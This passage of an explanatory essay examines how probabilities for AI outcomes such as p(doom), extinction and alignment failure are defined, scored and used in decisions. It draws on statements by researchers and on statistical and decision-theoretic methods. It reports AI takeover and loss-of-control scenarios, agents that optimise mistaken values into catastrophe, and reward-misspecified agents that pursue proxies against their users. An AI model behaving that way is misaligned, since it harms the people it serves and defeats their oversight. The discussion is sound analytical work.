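# Stating probabilities for AI outcomes that are undefined or cannot be measured

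## What it means for an AI outcome to lack a measure

People who build or study artificial intelligence often assign probabilities to its outcomes. One person gives a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, and another gives even odds that researchers will solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. Such a number is called a credence, a person's degree of belief that something is true, written from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. The best-known example is p(doom), a person's credence that AI will cause a catastrophe for humanity. According to the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay critical of the practice, the term began as an in-joke among online rationalists in the late 2000s and became widely known in 2023, after researchers signed an open letter on the dangers of AI.

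On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Within a day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him on X. Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that he also said Anthropic had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than the smartest people. The figure was his own, not the company's, and he called the risk from existing models low.

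Much of the argument that followed was about what kind of claim the 10% was. Many people took the post for a blunder or for fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Axios suggested instead that people inside a lab can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear something like Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance of disaster before takeoff. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, complained that the public takes such a figure for an expert estimate when it rests mostly on prior beliefs and judgment. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called it "a hunch with a percent sign". In a BBC interview quoted in NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer,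 said both that nobody knows how to estimate the risk and that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate".

In a Financial Times column of 23 September, the economics writer Tim Harford asked what a sensible estimate would look like. He turned to the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent decades grading experts' predictions. Tetlock's method is to tie the forecast to some objective measure, then set a deadline and wait. Harford called waiting "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the forecast is the death of all humans.

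### Events, measures and scores

In probability theory, an event is a set of possible outcomes. When a die is rolled once, "an even number" is the event made up of two, four and six. A probability measure assigns consistent weights to sets of possible outcomes, with a weight of 1 for the set of all outcomes. Among other requirements, the weights of two sets with nothing in common must add up to the weight of both together. A fair die has a weight of 1/6 on each face, so "even" gets 1/2. HuffPost Greece's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη θα μας αφανίσει;* ("Will artificial intelligence wipe us out?") explains that the chance of winning any prize in Britain's National Lottery, about 1 in 4.9 or 20.4%, follows from the rules of the game.

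Outside games, people first have to define the event. An event passes the clarity test if someone who knew every fact about the future could say, without further judgement, whether it happened. "The die shows an even number" passes, but "the game goes well" fails because someone who knew everything about the game would still have to decide what counts as "well".

A scoring rule can grade a forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier rule subtracts 1 from the stated probability if the event happened, or 0 if it did not, and squares the result, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. If nobody can determine whether the event happened, the forecast cannot be scored, because there is no 1 or 0 to subtract.

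The Brier rule is also proper, which means that stating one's true credence gives the best expected score. Suppose a forecaster's true credence is p and she states f. She expects to score

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on what she states, so she does best by setting f equal to p. If her true credence is 0.8, her expected penalty is 0.16 when she states 0.8 and 0.20 when she states 1.

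Statements about AI can go wrong because the outcome has no agreed boundary, because nobody can check whether it happened, or because people don't agree on what weights to put on the possibilities.

### No agreed boundary

"Alignment is solved" fails the clarity test. Someone with a complete record of every AI system in 2040, including what each one did and why, would still have to decide how well a system must behave to count as aligned. For example, they would have to decide whether a model that follows its developers' intentions in all but one case in a million is aligned, and whether the answer changes if that one case is a catastrophe. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic lacks a plan "to solve alignment for superintelligence" has the same defect, even though it contains no number.

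"Doom" also lacks a single agreed meaning. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) points out that some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. This ambiguity does practical harm because people quote a probability given for one meaning as if it applied to another. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a description that covers many outcomes in which most people survive. Scribner's explainer lists him at 10–25% for "a catastrophic outcome". Shendruk gives the same 10–25% in a table of p(doom) figures, having defined doom as human extinction.

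An outcome's boundary includes its deadline, and Hubinger's was misreported almost at once. A decade from September 2026 ends in September 2036, but Shendruk gave the date as 2030, as did The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* used "this decade" in the summary and "within the next decade" in the text. The error probably came from Coxon's post, in which he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade. Coxon gave no percentage, and readers seem to have combined his date with Hubinger's percentage.

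Hinton's figures show how much a deadline matters. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) reported his estimate as a 10–20% chance of extinction within three decades. At a constant risk, that is roughly 3.5–7% per decade, but on the BBC he accepted 10% for the next decade alone. He may have grown more worried, or he may expect the danger to come early. The difference could equally be due to guesswork, since he had told CNN a month before that anybody who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess.

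Even "AI kills all humans" is not precisely defined. According to MyJoyOnline, Hubinger did not spell out how it would happen. If a terrorist used a chatbot to design a virus that killed everyone, it is unclear whether that would count. The claim that AI *could* kill everyone might also be true even if nobody dies. Still, these are marginal cases, and most futures clearly either fit the description or don't.

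### No way to check

Extinction nearly passes the clarity test, but the test relies on an imaginary all-knowing observer, and no real person would survive to score the forecast. The Brier rule needs a single number, so we treat Hubinger's ">10%" as exactly 0.1. His score would then be 0.01 if people are still here in 2036 and 0.81 if they are not, though nobody would be alive to record the second score.

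This leaves a gap in the records and also stops the scoring rule from being proper. Scores exist only in futures where humanity survives, and in those futures a forecast of f always scores f². Forecasters therefore get the best recorded score by stating zero, whatever they believe. HuffPost Greece reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, recently put the chance of an AI apocalypse by 2030 at zero. If "apocalypse" here means extinction, his forecast will score perfectly in every future where anyone is left to score it, so a perfect score would not be evidence that he is right.

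The Cosmos Institute essay also objects that no outcome could show a p(doom) of 30% to be wrong. The same is true of a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, because a single outcome cannot refute any probability except 0 or 1. Weather forecasters earn trust over many forecasts, when it rains on about 30% of the days to which they gave 30%, and the essay accepts that the best human forecasters earn it the same way. Extinction, unlike rain, offers no series of cases to check. A record of good forecasts on elections and ceasefires may be evidence of a person's general judgement, but it cannot test the method she used for this one question.

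One way to avoid the problem is to forecast smaller disasters. Tetlock is part of a project called Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. Harford reported that they put the chance of the largest loss at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. People would be around to check these forecasts, though they might disagree about the cause, and we may learn something about the larger losses from the smaller ones. How much we can learn depends on whether extinction would be a bigger version of an ordinary accident, which people dispute.

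Other outcomes are hard to check for more ordinary reasons. Paul Christiano, a former alignment chief at OpenAI who joined its board that same week, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects "we will permanently lose control of it". (He has also published a much longer list of probabilities for separate bad outcomes.) No one could ever confirm that the loss was permanent. The forecast is also conditional, so it can't be tested if nobody builds superintelligence that way.

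### No agreed weights

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that for almost any goal a superintelligent AI might have, keeping humans around would not be the best way to reach it. People often shorten this to the claim that most possible AI goals are harmful. Even if everyone agreed on what "harmful" means, "most" would still require a measure over goals, and there is no given measure. If we list three goals (make paperclips, make staples and help people) and count them equally, two out of three are harmful. If we merge the first two into "make office supplies", one out of two is harmful, although nothing about the world has changed. Anyone who claims that most goals are harmful therefore has to explain why one weighting deserves more trust than another.

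Extinction forecasts have the same defect, even though extinction is a much clearer event. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues that anyone who assigns a probability to a one-off event must first decide what kind of event it is. AI extinction might be a case of new technology going wrong, a species-level catastrophe, or an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence, and each choice suggests a different probability. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay reposted in October 2026, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor examine the comparisons forecasters have tried, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution. They find that none bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They concede that the problem is a matter of degree. A car insurer's estimates might shift by a tolerable 20% depending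 on which past drivers it looks at, whereas credences in AI extinction run from about zero to above 99%.

The table sorts six of these statements.

| Statement | Agreed boundary? | Can people check it? | Agreed weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: over 10% that AI kills all humans within a decade | Mostly | Only if humanity survives | No |
| Hubinger: no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence | No | No, until someone defines "solve" | Does not arise, as he gives no probability |
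| Amodei: 25% that things go "really, really badly" | No | Only in the extreme cases | No |
| Christiano: permanent loss of control without more robust alignment | No | No | No |
| Huang: zero chance of an AI apocalypse by 2030 | Partly | Only if humanity survives | No |
| Most possible AI goals are harmful | Partly | No | No |

Most of the statements have more than one defect, and the defects are not independent. If an outcome has no defined boundary, it usually can't be checked either, because nobody can tell whether an undefined thing has happened. But an outcome that can't be checked may still have a clear boundary, as extinction does.

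### Acting on a number that nobody can score

A decision comes before the outcome and a score comes after it, so the lack of a score does not stop anyone from using a credence to decide. The usual method is expected value: multiply the probability of each outcome by how good or bad it would be, and add up. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, does this in a line. He is a mathematician who agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. If mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he reasons, the expected saving is over eight million lives, which is a thousandth of the world's population. The sum uses only the size of the cut, so a person at 5% and a person at 50% can both accept it. (That mathematicians could achieve such a cut is, of course, another credence that nobody can check.)

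Many decisions require knowing only whether the probability p is above some threshold. Suppose a precaution costs c and removes a fraction r of the risk of a loss L. It is worth taking if p × r × L is greater than c, which means p must be greater than c/(rL). If the precaution costs a thousandth of the loss and halves the risk, it is worth taking at any p above 0.2%. Someone who puts p at 1% and someone who puts it at 30% should then both take it, and they don't need to settle their disagreement first. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* relies on this kind of threshold in its claim that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive is enough to justify urgent investigation and precautions. The Irish Times asked whether a 10% chance of extinction by 2030 was a reason to stop paying into a pension. For most savers it is not, since they still have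 a 90% chance of needing the money.

Disagreement about a probability becomes a problem when a precaution is burdensome and the threshold for taking it falls in the middle of the range of people's estimates. Gowers wondered whether, if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he could look his small grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it. That decision concerns his own life, so his own credence is the right one to use. Narayanan and Kapoor accept private decisions of this kind, but they object to governments imposing burdens on other people, for example by restricting the open release of AI models, based on a probability that no one can justify to the people affected. The lack of a score for these forecasts matters here because a track record is one of the few reasons people have to trust a stranger's credence.

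The Cosmos Institute essay suggests that governments do without a probability for AI outcomes. They could fund a mix of approaches and set limits on harms they can observe, much as they fund pandemic preparedness without a headline probability. This comparison is less helpful than it looks because pandemic planners do have a probability. A widely used estimate puts the chance of another pandemic as severe as Covid-19 at 2–3% a year. And a government that splits its budget between pandemics and AI is judging how likely each one is, even if no official writes that judgment down.

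For decisions, an outcome without a clear boundary is a worse problem than a forecast that can't be scored. Calculating expected value means multiplying a probability by the size of the loss, and Amodei gives 25% without specifying the loss. If "really, really badly" means a long recession, the probability needed to justify a costly precaution is high, and 25% may not reach it. If it means everyone dies, 25% is far above almost any threshold. Harford tells a story about planners at a large mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast may well have been accurate, but they had not considered whether the demand would be for mainframes or for laptops and games consoles.

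## Differences that are always present and differences large enough to matter

Someone who gives a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" doesn't say how badly. People who give a probability that AI will be misaligned also usually don't say how misaligned it would have to be, and if any amount counts, the probability is close to 100% before anyone examines an AI system. Statisticians met the same problem decades ago in other subjects.

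### Why the answer is already known

Researchers in psychology or medicine usually run a significance test to find out whether two things differ, for example whether patients recover faster on drug A than on drug B. They assume that the true difference is exactly zero and calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one in their data. If the answer is below 5%, they reject that assumption and report a "significant" difference.

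The statistician John Tukey (1991), in *The Philosophy of Multiple Comparisons*, thought it foolish to ask whether the effects of A and B differ, because they "are always different—in some decimal place". The remark appears in *Everything Is Correlated*, an anthology of similar passages going back to 1904. In a passage from 1950, the statistician I. J. Good points out that no real die is perfectly symmetrical, so every die is loaded and the only open question is how heavily.

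The psychologist Paul Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, explained why exact ties are so rare. Suppose researchers time schoolchildren as they name colours and then compare the children by their fathers' religion. The average times would match exactly only if every cause of quick colour-naming, such as vocabulary or the wish to please a teacher, had the same average in each group, or if the differences cancelled out exactly. Meehl and his colleague David Lykken examined 45 variables, such as birth order, religion and interest in woodworking, in data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high school seniors. They found a statistically significant relationship in 91% of the pairs of variables.

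In *The Earth Is Round (p < .05)* (1994), another psychologist, Jacob Cohen, named the hypothesis that a difference is exactly zero the "nil hypothesis" and said it is always false. A large enough sample will detect any difference that exists, so a significant result may show only that the sample was large. But these differences can still be substantial. Cohen noted that many of the relationships in Minnesota data on 57,000 students were too large to dismiss as a by-product of the sample size.

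*The Earth is Flat* (2019) objects that researchers usually want to know the direction of a difference, not only that it exists, and nobody knows in advance whether, for example, most people are left-handed or right-handed. Tukey also thought direction was the first thing to ask about. Meehl gave it less weight because a worthless theory will predict the direction correctly about half the time.

Stanley Mulaik and colleagues raised a different objection in a 1997 chapter excerpted in *Everything Is Correlated*. They argued that calling the null hypothesis always false is itself a claim about the world, which people can support only by testing. If researchers randomly assign people to two groups and treat both identically, they should expect no difference, and if they find one, they look for a mistake in the experiment. Cohen had also allowed an exception for randomised experiments.

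An AI system's aims are more like the Minnesota data. Developers train a model on examples and ratings that capture part of what they want. To match their intentions exactly, the model would have to agree with them in every situation, including ones they have never thought about, and weigh one good against another in the same proportions. People's values also differ, which is the premise of AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values*, so an AI that copied one person's values perfectly would still be slightly wrong for her neighbour.

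The probability of misalignment in the strict sense, meaning any difference at all, is therefore about 1, both for a chatbot that uses slightly too many exclamation marks and for a system that would kill everyone if it could. This is an always-present difference: it is certain to exist to some degree, so reporting that it exists is uninformative. Meehl noticed that better instruments make this problem worse. Likewise, as tests for misalignment become more sensitive, researchers will find some of it in more systems, even if the systems are improving.

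### Choosing the size first

Statisticians address this by deciding in advance how large a difference must be to matter, which they call the smallest effect size of interest. For example, medical researchers often measure back pain by asking patients to mark a point on a 100 mm line. According to *Making 'null effects' informative*, they treat 9 mm as the smallest difference that matters, because patients start to say they feel "slightly better" instead of the same at roughly that point.

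An equivalence test then checks whether the true difference is smaller than 9 mm in either direction. The psychologist Daniël Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends using two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data rule out a difference of 9 mm or more in favour of the first treatment, and the other does the same for the second. If the data rule out both, the researcher can treat the two treatments as equivalent for practical purposes. At the usual 5% level, this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −9 and +9 mm. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes the opposite procedure, a minimum-effect test, which checks whether the difference is larger than the smallest one of interest.

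If the interval runs from 1 to 5 mm, the difference is real, since the interval excludes zero, but too small to matter. An interval from 11 to 17 mm shows a difference large enough to matter, while one from 2 to 16 mm leaves open whether the difference is large enough. All three results would be statistically significant on an ordinary test.

Researchers must choose the threshold before they see the data, because otherwise they can pick one that their result happens to clear. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of how training a model on narrow bad behaviour can make it behave badly more widely, fixed a band of ±0.4 standard deviations before the run. It then reported a "bounded absence", meaning that any selectivity in the measured effect was smaller than 0.4 standard deviations on that instrument and at that sample size.

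They also warned that their 195 test items came from only 75 prompts, so the items were not fully independent. If all 195 items are counted as independent, the smallest effect they could reliably detect was 0.335 standard deviations. That figure is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so if only the 75 prompts count, it could be as high as 0.54, which is wider than the band.

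*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of AI models that grade text, takes its margins from the data. It therefore does not call any of its results equivalence, and it treats one margin, of ±0.427, as inconclusive.

These tests give a verdict, but people who discuss AI risk want a probability. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) describes a Bayesian method that can produce one. A computer draws many possible values of the effect, and values that are more likely given the data come up more often. An effect has practical relevance if its absolute value exceeds a stated threshold ε. The share of draws that meet this condition is the probability that the difference is large enough to matter. A threshold event is any event, like this one, in which a difference or harm exceeds a stated size.

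### A worked example

Let D be the number of times per thousand tasks that an AI agent does something its user would have forbidden. Nobody knows D for next year's agent, but a forecaster can spread her credence over its possible values. Suppose she uses a lognormal distribution, so the natural logarithm of D follows a bell curve. She sets the median of D at 1 and the standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, at 1. Her credence that D lies between 0.37 and 2.7 is then about two in three.

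For any threshold d above zero, the probability that D exceeds it is

P(D > d) = 1 − Φ(ln d / σ),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. For d = 3 and σ = 1, ln 3 is about 1.10, and about 14% of the curve lies above that. The table compares her with a second forecaster who has the same median but is less sure of it, with σ = 2.

| Threshold event | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
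|---|---|---|
| D above 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D above 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D above 3 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| D above 10 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

Both forecasters are certain that the agent will be misaligned to some degree, and both think D is as likely to be above 1 as below it. But the second forecaster gives ten or more forbidden actions per thousand tasks about twelve times the probability that the first does. The first two rows don't show that disagreement, which would matter to a company deciding whether to let the agent handle its payroll.

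A forecaster can truthfully say that the probability of misalignment is 100%, 50% or 1%, if each figure refers to a different threshold for how much misalignment counts. If she doesn't state the threshold, her listeners will assume their own.

### Whether small differences in aims stay small in effect

D counts forbidden actions but does not measure how much harm each one does. This omission matters mainly if small differences in aims can have large effects. Some people who work on AI risk think that a small error in an AI's aims could ruin everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that human value is "fragile", meaning that if something powerful optimises the world for a slightly wrong version of our values, the result will be worth almost nothing to us.

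Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) expressed this mathematically in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In their model, researchers train an agent until its values pass a test of similarity to human values, then release it to optimise the world. One example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches, which can be set in four ways. People value the settings at 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, and 0 if both turn and crash. The agent agrees about the first three settings but values the crash at 1.

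How much harm this does depends on how hard the agent optimises. One of the paper's formulas multiplies each setting's starting probability by e^(kg), where g is the agent's value for that setting and k is its optimising power, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If all four settings start out equally likely, the expected value to people is as follows.

| Optimising power k | Agent with exactly human values | Agent wrong about one setting |
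|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

A weak agent with the error does about as well as chance, while a strong one almost always crashes the trains. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no state of the world perfect, a test that allows disagreement about even one state can pass an agent this bad. Twenty switches have more than a million possible settings, and the test would have to check all of them.

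Is that a small difference, though? The agent is wrong about only one setting in four, but about that one it could not be more wrong. Suppose the test instead limited the largest gap, so that the agent's value g(x) and the human value f(x) never differed by more than ε in any state x. Call the agent's favourite state a and the people's favourite b. Then

f(a) ≥ g(a) − ε ≥ g(b) − ε ≥ f(b) − 2ε.

The middle step holds because the agent likes a at least as much as b. With ε = 0.05, people lose at most 0.1, however powerful the agent is. So small differences stay small if "small" refers to the largest gap, but they may not if it refers to the share of states in dispute. In *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of the work, Winter Cross accepts that a limit on the largest gap rules out the most severe cases. She doubts that anyone could guarantee such a limit, since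 a single unchecked state can break it.

She also accepts that the theorems show only that catastrophic agents can pass the tests, not how likely training is to produce one. Estimating that likelihood would require weighting the possible errors. One natural choice gives simpler errors more weight, but this runs into the paperclips-and-staples problem again, because simplicity depends on the language used to describe the errors. Cross reports that changing the language can make the probability of catastrophe as large or as small as one likes.

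Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, studied an error that seems easier to make. Their agent can pass through a state with a reward of −1 to reach a prize, and then has to wait a long time before it can try again. If the prize is worth 100 and the wait averages 1,000 steps, going for the prize earns about 0.1 per step. Suppose training wrongly gives the −1 state a reward of 5, because people were willing to go there. Under the reward it has learned, the agent does better by staying in that state forever and earning 5 per step. The people who wanted the prize then get −1 per step, the worst possible result.

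Marklund and colleagues show that a common way of learning rewards from people's choices can produce this confusion, because people choose things partly for what they lead to. Their proof covers one small example, but they expect the problem to appear more widely where the best states are hard to revisit and the states that lead to them are easy to stay in.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) provides some evidence from trained agents as well. Researchers trained agents on nine faulty rewards and scored them by the true ones. In a traffic simulation, for example, a faulty reward might give the wrong relative weight to commuting time and acceleration. Training on some of the faulty rewards lowered the true reward, while training on others did not. Some of the failures appeared suddenly as the researchers gave the agents more capacity. These results count against the claims that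 small errors are always harmless or always fatal.

People who doubt that value is fragile point out that the frightening results come from unlimited optimisation, which real systems may never approach. An assistant with a slightly skewed idea of honesty would behave much like an honest one in most office work. Designers could also limit how strongly an agent optimises. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the top 10% of its options instead of taking the best one. If it wrongly ranks one disastrous option first among a thousand, it has a 1% chance of choosing that option, whereas a full optimiser would certainly choose it.

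*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which an agent that optimises for an incomplete list of what people want drives their overall welfare arbitrarily low. It also shows that letting people revise the list over time can lead to better results.

Both sides can cite the fact that human values differ. If slight differences were fatal, we should fear a powerful neighbour almost as much as a powerful machine, which may seem like a reason to doubt that slight differences are fatal. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, quoted by AI Impacts, takes the fear seriously. He thinks that people's values agree in familiar cases but diverge when pushed to extremes. For instance, a classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss, while a negative utilitarian would prefer it empty. The counterargument is that people might largely agree after enough reflection.

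On the evidence so far, a small difference in aims can have an enormous effect if the agent optimises very hard and nobody can correct it. We don't know how often real training produces both conditions. Small differences could also matter if they accumulate. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* cautions that effects too small for its tests to detect might still build up as one round of AI output feeds into the next. A drift of 1% per round would compound to a factor of 2.7 over a hundred rounds.

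This affects which threshold to use. Suppose harm equals D multiplied by some factor A, and the first forecaster wants the probability that harm exceeds 10. If A is 1, that probability is P(D > 10), or about 0.01. If A is 10, it is P(D > 1), or 0.5. Two people who agree completely about an AI's aims but assume different values of A could therefore give probabilities that differ by a factor of nearly fifty. It is better to put the threshold on the harm itself, as in surveys of AI researchers about extinction.

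### When a difference between two credences matters

Two people's credences always differ at some decimal place, as do the effects of two drugs. In both cases, the useful question is whether the difference is large enough to matter. For credences, we can answer this by checking whether the difference would change a decision.

By the expected-value rule described earlier, a precaution that costs c and would certainly prevent a loss L is worth taking when p is greater than c/L. If it costs a twentieth of the loss, the threshold is 0.05. Two people with credences of 0.10 and 0.60 should both take it, despite the gap of 50 percentage points. A gap of two points is enough to change the decision if one person is at 0.04 and the other at 0.06, because only the second should take the precaution. No fixed gap counts as large for every purpose, since a difference affects the decision only when the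 threshold lies between the two credences.

The distance between each credence and the threshold also matters. By her own estimate, a person who wrongly skips the precaution gives up p × L − c, or (p − c/L) × L. At 0.06 that is 1% of the loss, and at 0.60 it is 55%. A small change in credence would flip the decisions of people close to the threshold, but they also lose the least by deciding wrongly.

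*Everything Is Correlated* quotes William Gosset, a brewery statistician, who wrote in 1904 that the odds an experimenter should ask for depend partly on "the importance of the issues at stake". Similarly, anyone who wants a more precise p(doom) could first ask which decision it would change. If a government would do the same thing at every credence between 10% and 90%, narrowing the range from 20–70% to 35–45% isn't worth the effort.

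### Is p(doom) worth one bit?

One podcast host who asks his guests for their p(doom) defends the question by saying that the answer carries about one bit of useful information, the amount one learns from a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. He wants to know whether a guest gives a probability between 10% and 90% or is very sure one way or the other. He concedes that if nearly everyone fell inside that range, debating whether the number is 30% or 70% would be a waste of time.

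The size of the claim is about right for his guests. He reports that more than a third of them don't accept the range. If the share is exactly a third, the expected information is

−(1/3) log₂(1/3) − (2/3) log₂(2/3) ≈ 0.92 bits.

In a group where 95% of people fall inside the range, the information drops to 0.29 bits. The range is also poorly placed for making decisions, because it groups a guest at 0.1% with one at 95%, and they would disagree about almost any precaution. Listeners would find it more useful to know whether the guest's credence is above c/L for the decision being discussed.

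One objection is that people have different thresholds. They bear different shares of the burden, and they disagree about how bad the loss would be, for example whether to count the people who would never be born. Suppose three listeners have thresholds of 1%, 5% and 30%, and a speaker says only that her credence is above 5%. The first two listeners know what she would advise in their position, but the third doesn't, because her credence could be 10% or 60%.

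Three thresholds divide the scale into four ranges, so identifying the range a credence falls in can take two bits. A single government also has many thresholds, perhaps 0.1% for making companies report accidents and 20% for halting their research. The objection therefore refutes the one-bit claim as a general rule. One bit can be enough for one person making one decision, but a credence stated in public has to serve many decisions, so the speaker should give the number.

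The other objection is that when the stakes are very large, even a difference of 0.001 matters. In Gowers' calculation, work that cuts the probability of extinction by 0.1% is worth eight million lives. But that 0.1% is a change in the risk itself, not a difference between two people's credences. If the threshold is 0.05, people with credences of 0.100 and 0.101 should do the same thing, whether the loss is eight lives or eight billion.

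Larger stakes, L, lower the threshold, c/L. If the threshold is 0.0005, people with credences of 0.0001 and 0.0011 should act differently, even though their credences differ by exactly 0.001. So the objection holds for people whose credences are close to zero, who may wrongly think they agree that the risk is negligible. The objection makes no difference to a yes-or-no decision of this kind for most of the figures in the public argument, which run from a few per cent upwards.

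Small differences in probability do matter when setting a budget. The most a complete remedy could be worth is p × L, the probability of the loss times its size, so adding 0.001 to p raises that limit by a thousandth of L. But using a difference that small requires a credence that is reliable to the third decimal place. In forecasting tournaments, rounding good forecasters' probabilities made them somewhat less accurate, but those questions could be checked later. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 10% on Monday and 12% on Friday has changed their estimate by 0.02, which is twenty times as large as 0.001.

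## Putting a probability on an outcome with no agreed boundary

In April 2023 Paul Christiano, who has since joined OpenAI's board, published a list of his probabilities for bad outcomes from AI. He had quoted a few figures on a podcast and seen people misinterpret them. His main answers were:

- 22% that AI takes over, meaning that AI systems govern the world and people have failed to build ones that share their values or care much about helping them
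- 20% that most people die within ten years of powerful AI, which he defined as AI able to make human labour obsolete (11% through a takeover and 9% in other ways, such as a more destructive war)
- 46% that humanity irreversibly damages its future within the same ten years

Christiano's 46% combines three outcomes that don't overlap: takeover (22%), mass death without a takeover (9%), and other failures such as a permanent dystopia (15%). Someone reporting his p(doom) could give 11%, 20%, 22% or 46% without misquoting him.

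| Future | Probability |
|---|---|
| Deadly takeover: AI takes over and most people die | 11% |
| Survivable takeover: AI takes over and most people live | 11% |
| Mass death without a takeover | 9% |
| Other lasting damage | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

The division is slightly rough, because some people might die in a takeover after the ten years end. Christiano told readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might give 50% one day and 33% or 66% the next. The decimals below are only there so readers can check the arithmetic.

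He has since been less willing to give numbers. In September 2026, he warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Raj, 2026, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces lectures from that November in which he called the risk of a takeover within three years high. He added that no quantitative model or comparison with past cases could show whether the probability was 10% or 50%.

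His definition had also changed. In the lectures, a takeover meant that AI systems pursuing goals are in charge of Earth as people are today, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person facing the US military. A takeover by AI systems devoted to human welfare could fit that description, but the 2023 definition excluded it. The 2023 list therefore no longer reflects his views, but it is detailed enough to show how people can use a word like "doom".

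### Reporting a range

A sharpening of a vague word is a precise definition that someone could adopt without misusing the word. One way to put a probability on "doom" is to estimate it under every sharpening and report the lowest and highest results. On Christiano's list, the lowest is 11%, if doom means a deadly takeover, and the highest is 46%, if it means any irreversible damage.

This range does not mean that Christiano is unsure whether his credence is 11% or 46%. He holds both credences, about different events. New evidence about AI could move both figures without bringing them closer together, whereas agreement on a definition would close the gap at once. (People also report ranges when they have too little evidence, which is a separate matter.)

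The range depends on which precise definitions of doom people accept. If doom meant the death of everyone, the lower figure would fall, though Christiano didn't say how far. The upper figure could rise a long way if doom meant existential catastrophe as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, which includes anything that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential. If AI left humanity the solar system and kept every other star for itself, that would fit Bostrom's definition, though some people would call it a good outcome. One forum commenter suggested that optimists who put doom at 10–20% might put existential catastrophe, in Bostrom's sense, at 90–98%.

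A narrow range can also hide how much the definitions differ. If the only acceptable definitions were "AI takes over" and "most people die", the range would be 20–22%, but there would still be a 20% chance of a future that meets one definition and not the other, either a takeover that most people survive or mass death without a takeover.

### Averaging over the definitions

To get a single number, we can give each definition a weight and take the average. Suppose the weights are 0.2 for a deadly takeover, 0.3 for mass death from any cause, 0.3 for any takeover and 0.2 for any lasting damage. The result is

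(0.2 × 11%) + (0.3 × 20%) + (0.3 × 22%) + (0.2 × 46%) = 24%.

The meaning of the 24% figure depends on what the weights measure. If they are the shares of an audience who use the word in each way, then 24% is the probability that a randomly chosen listener would call the future "doom". That is useful to someone about to use the word with that audience, but it isn't the probability of any one event.

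Without a survey, any choice of weights is arbitrary, even equal weights. Equal weights give 24.75% for these four definitions. If we add a fifth, "AI takes over or most people die", with a probability of 31%, the average rises to 26%, although Christiano's beliefs haven't changed. The same thing happened earlier when we counted paperclips and staples as one goal instead of two.

### Counting a future as partly doom

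Lotfi Zadeh, the computer scientist who founded fuzzy logic, proposed another method in *Probability measures of fuzzy events* (1968). A fuzzy event is one to which an outcome can belong to some degree between 0 and 1. Its probability is the expected degree:

P(doom) = sum over all futures x of P(x) × d(x),

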